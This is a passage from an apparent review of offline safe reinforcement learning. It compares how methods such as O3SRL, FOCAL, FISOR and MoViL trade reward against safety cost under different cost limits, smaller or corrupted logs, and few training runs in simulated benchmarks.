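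The last row of the table shows that safe-only filtering can fail under a strict cost limit. Under the original benchmark's more lenient limits, a policy cloned from the safe trajectories averaged 0.84 times the permitted cost on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Under a limit of 5, it averages twice the permitted cost and is safe on only one of eight tasks. A stricter filter leaves fewer trajectories to learn from, and each mistake uses up a larger share of the smaller allowance.

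### What a stricter limit costs in reward

Differences in reward between methods reflect both how much reward is given up for safety and how good the algorithms are. Testing one algorithm under different safety limits separates these effects more cleanly. Chemingui and colleagues did this with O3SRL on BallRun, DroneRun, BallCircle and DroneCircle. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the four tasks, calculated from their results.

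| Cost limit | Normalised reward | Raw cost | Reward on BallRun | Reward on DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.58 | 26.4 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 7.1 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Tightening the cost limit from 40 to 5 lowers O3SRL's reward by 0.16 on average. The loss varies widely between tasks and is 0.28 on BallRun but 0.06 on DroneRun. Part of it comes from excess caution, because O3SRL incurs only a quarter of the cost allowed under the limit of 5.

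The same paper varies the maximum penalty weight that O3SRL can place on cost, with the cost limit set at 5. Averaged over all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, a maximum weight of 2 gives a reward of 0.62 at four times the cost limit. A maximum of 5 gives 0.51 at 0.16 times the limit, and a maximum of 10 gives 0.46 at 0.09 times. Raising the maximum from 2 to 5 therefore lowers reward by 0.11 but brings the average cost within the limit. Raising it to 10 lowers reward by another 0.05, although the average cost is already well below the limit.

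The DroneCircle experiments also included policies trained with five fixed penalty weights. From the lowest weight to the highest, the reward / cost results were 0.90 / 18.18, 0.86 / 16.52, 0.55 / 2.47, 0.47 / 0.00 and 0.39 / 0.00. Cost falls by a factor of nearly seven between the second weight and the third and reaches zero at the fourth, so none of these weights gives a cost just below the limit. O3SRL, which adjusts the weight, gets 0.49 / 0.23, barely better than the best safe fixed weight. Adjustment helps more under a limit of 40, where the reward is 0.65 against 0.52.

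A lower cost limit does not always produce a safer policy. Zheng and colleagues trained several methods that constrain average cost, with three different limits in three environments, and in some cases a lower limit led to a higher final cost. They conclude that such methods need the limit tuned separately for each task. A developer cannot tell from the log whether a lower limit will make the policy safer.

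### Whether closeness to the log lowers cost

Sweeps over the cost multiplier show the effect of weighting cost more heavily while the weight on closeness to the log stays fixed. On a mixed log, increasing the weight on closeness can make a policy safer or less safe. The junction example can illustrate this, with the critic that mistakes the off-road route for a safe one, the cost multiplier fixed at 6.2, and $\alpha$, the weight on closeness, increasing.

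| α | Shortcut | Off-road | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 66% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 24% | 5% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 32% | 1% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 44% | 0.2% | 0.45 |

Raising $\alpha$ holds the policy closer to the log, which at first keeps the robot off the misjudged route and lowers cost. Raising it further mainly pulls the robot towards the shortcut that half the drivers took, and cost rises again towards the log's own 0.5. If the log contained only careful trips, cost would fall without rising again. Increasing the cost multiplier along with $\alpha$ could cancel the rise, provided the cost critic estimates the shortcut's cost correctly.

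The published sweeps test this pattern only indirectly. One of them varies FOCAL's sampling range, and a narrower range keeps the policy nearer to the most typical logged action. When Keswani and colleagues narrowed a fixed range from 1.0 to 0.1, cost rose at each step on DroneRun, but on CarGoal1 it fell and then rose slightly. These differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs. FOCAL's code also clips every latent coordinate at ±0.5. At a range of 1.0, about 62% of the coordinates end up on that boundary, so even the widest setting in the sweep is not very wide.

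MoViL treats a state as feasible only if its probability of a safe logged continuation reaches a threshold. Wang and Zhang varied this threshold. On DroneCircle, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 cut cost substantially and lowered reward. At 0.3, cost rose again and reward kept falling. This is likely because a stricter threshold makes the safety check reject more actions, so the agent relies more on its cost critic, which did worse than the full method when used alone to choose actions. On CarCircle, reward held steady up to a threshold of 0.1 and then fell with little reduction in cost. On the medium MetaDrive road with dense traffic, changing the threshold had little effect.

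Increasing the number of candidate actions trades reward for safety more predictably. On Walker2dVelocity, going from one candidate to 64 cut FOCAL's cost from 0.50 to 0.31 and its reward from 0.75 to 0.69. On CarPush1, Zheng and colleagues found that adding candidates or lowering the expectile that defines feasibility made FISOR more cautious. Neither change had much effect on whether it met the limit.

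Cost therefore does not fall steadily in these sweeps. The upturns on DroneRun and DroneCircle fit the pattern at the junction but do not establish its cause. Finding the cause would require varying the closeness penalty itself and repeating that sweep on logs with different shares of unsafe trips.

### Smaller logs and false labels

The DSRL benchmark includes tools for degrading its logs. Liu and colleagues trained each method on different fractions of the trajectories and averaged the results for the Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Smaller logs made BCQ-Lag and CPQ noticeably less safe, but CDT still performed well. BCQ-Lag and CPQ both depend on a cost critic, which has fewer violations to train on when the log shrinks, while CDT imitates labelled trajectories.

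In their outlier test, they took high-cost trajectories, relabelled them as low-cost and raised their recorded rewards. This made some of the most dangerous behaviour in the log look like the best available. Several methods, including CPQ, performed worse. Safe-only filtering offers no protection, because a filter that uses the false labels keeps the altered trajectories. A broken collision sensor could corrupt a company's log in a similar way.

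The newer methods have been tested less severely. Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL and FISOR on either a quarter or half of the trajectories for four tasks, and both methods stayed within the cost limit in every case. With a quarter of the data, FOCAL's reward fell from 0.55 to 0.47 on BallCircle and from 0.34 to 0.26 on AntRun. On DroneCircle its reward held steady, but its cost rose from zero to 0.53 times the limit. FISOR's cost on AntRun rose from 0.03 to 0.67. The 0.03 is one of the figures that match the 2024 table, so this comparison may combine two sets of runs.

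MoViL kept its performance on three tasks when Wang and Zhang cut the data for its safety classifiers to a quarter, but the cloned policy and the cost critic still used the whole log. The random cut also left the proportion of violations roughly unchanged, so the result does not show how MoViL would perform on a log with many trajectories but very few accidents.

### What three training runs can establish

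Keswani and colleagues average every score over three training runs, with 20 test episodes for each. FOCAL counts as safe on CarGoal2, where its normalised cost has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 across the runs. Cost is never negative, so two of the three policies must have had costs close to zero and the third a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the permitted level.

Similar arithmetic shows that at least one FOCAL run exceeded the limit on CarButton2 and on two of the hard MetaDrive roads, as did at least one FISOR run on CarGoal1 and on Walker2dVelocity. A developer deploys a single trained policy, so the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy matters more than the average across runs. Three runs are too few to estimate that share well. If one run in five produced an unsafe policy, all three would still be safe about half the time.

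A policy that scores zero cost in testing may still commit violations. If 60 independent episodes pass without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 5% per episode at the usual 95% confidence level. FOCAL's cost is 0.00 on ten of the 26 tasks, none of them in MetaDrive or among the four car navigation tasks. Its MetaDrive average of 0.70 passes the benchmark, but it corresponds to 3.5 units of cost per trip, from collisions and leaving the road, and would not be acceptable where all violations are banned.

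The results also depend on which tasks are tested. DSRL has 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues each report nine of them, and neither selection includes the Point robot. Chemingui and colleagues tested FISOR on the two PointCircle tasks and found costs of 14.93 and 18.02 times the limit, compared with 1.31 and 0.55 times for O3SRL. They also found that FISOR exceeded the limit on Walker2dVelocity, with a cost of 1.92 times the limit, while its cost in the FOCAL comparison was 0.97 times the limit.

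Tuning raises a more basic difficulty. Chemingui and colleagues object that choosing a fixed penalty weight for cost would usually require trial runs in the environment, which the offline setting forbids. The objection also applies to the maximum penalty weight in their own method. A maximum of 2 led to four times the permitted cost, and they identified 5 as a robust choice by comparing test results. Keswani and colleagues chose 16 candidate actions in the same way, as did Wang and Zhang their threshold of 0.1. FOCAL and FISOR each use one group of settings for all 26 tasks, which limits how closely the settings can be fitted to any single task. Only trials on a new machine would show whether those settings suit it.

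### From simulators to real systems

Liu and colleagues list DSRL's reliance on three simulators as a limitation and ask for more varied data, ideally from the real world. Their logs come from agents that had already learned by trial and error in those simulators. The logs record every violation, and new policies are tested in the same simulators that produced the data. A log from a real vehicle fleet may miss violations that no sensor detected, and the roads and vehicles change after recording ends.

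The papers on FOCAL, MoViL and O3SRL report only simulated experiments, and Chemingui and colleagues name real applications as future work. Keswani and colleagues cite an industrial example, DeepThermal, a 2022 system that uses offline reinforcement learning to optimise combustion in thermal power plants. Results from a power plant would be evidence about DeepThermal and its controls, but could not show whether FOCAL's hazard critic would detect danger on a real machine.
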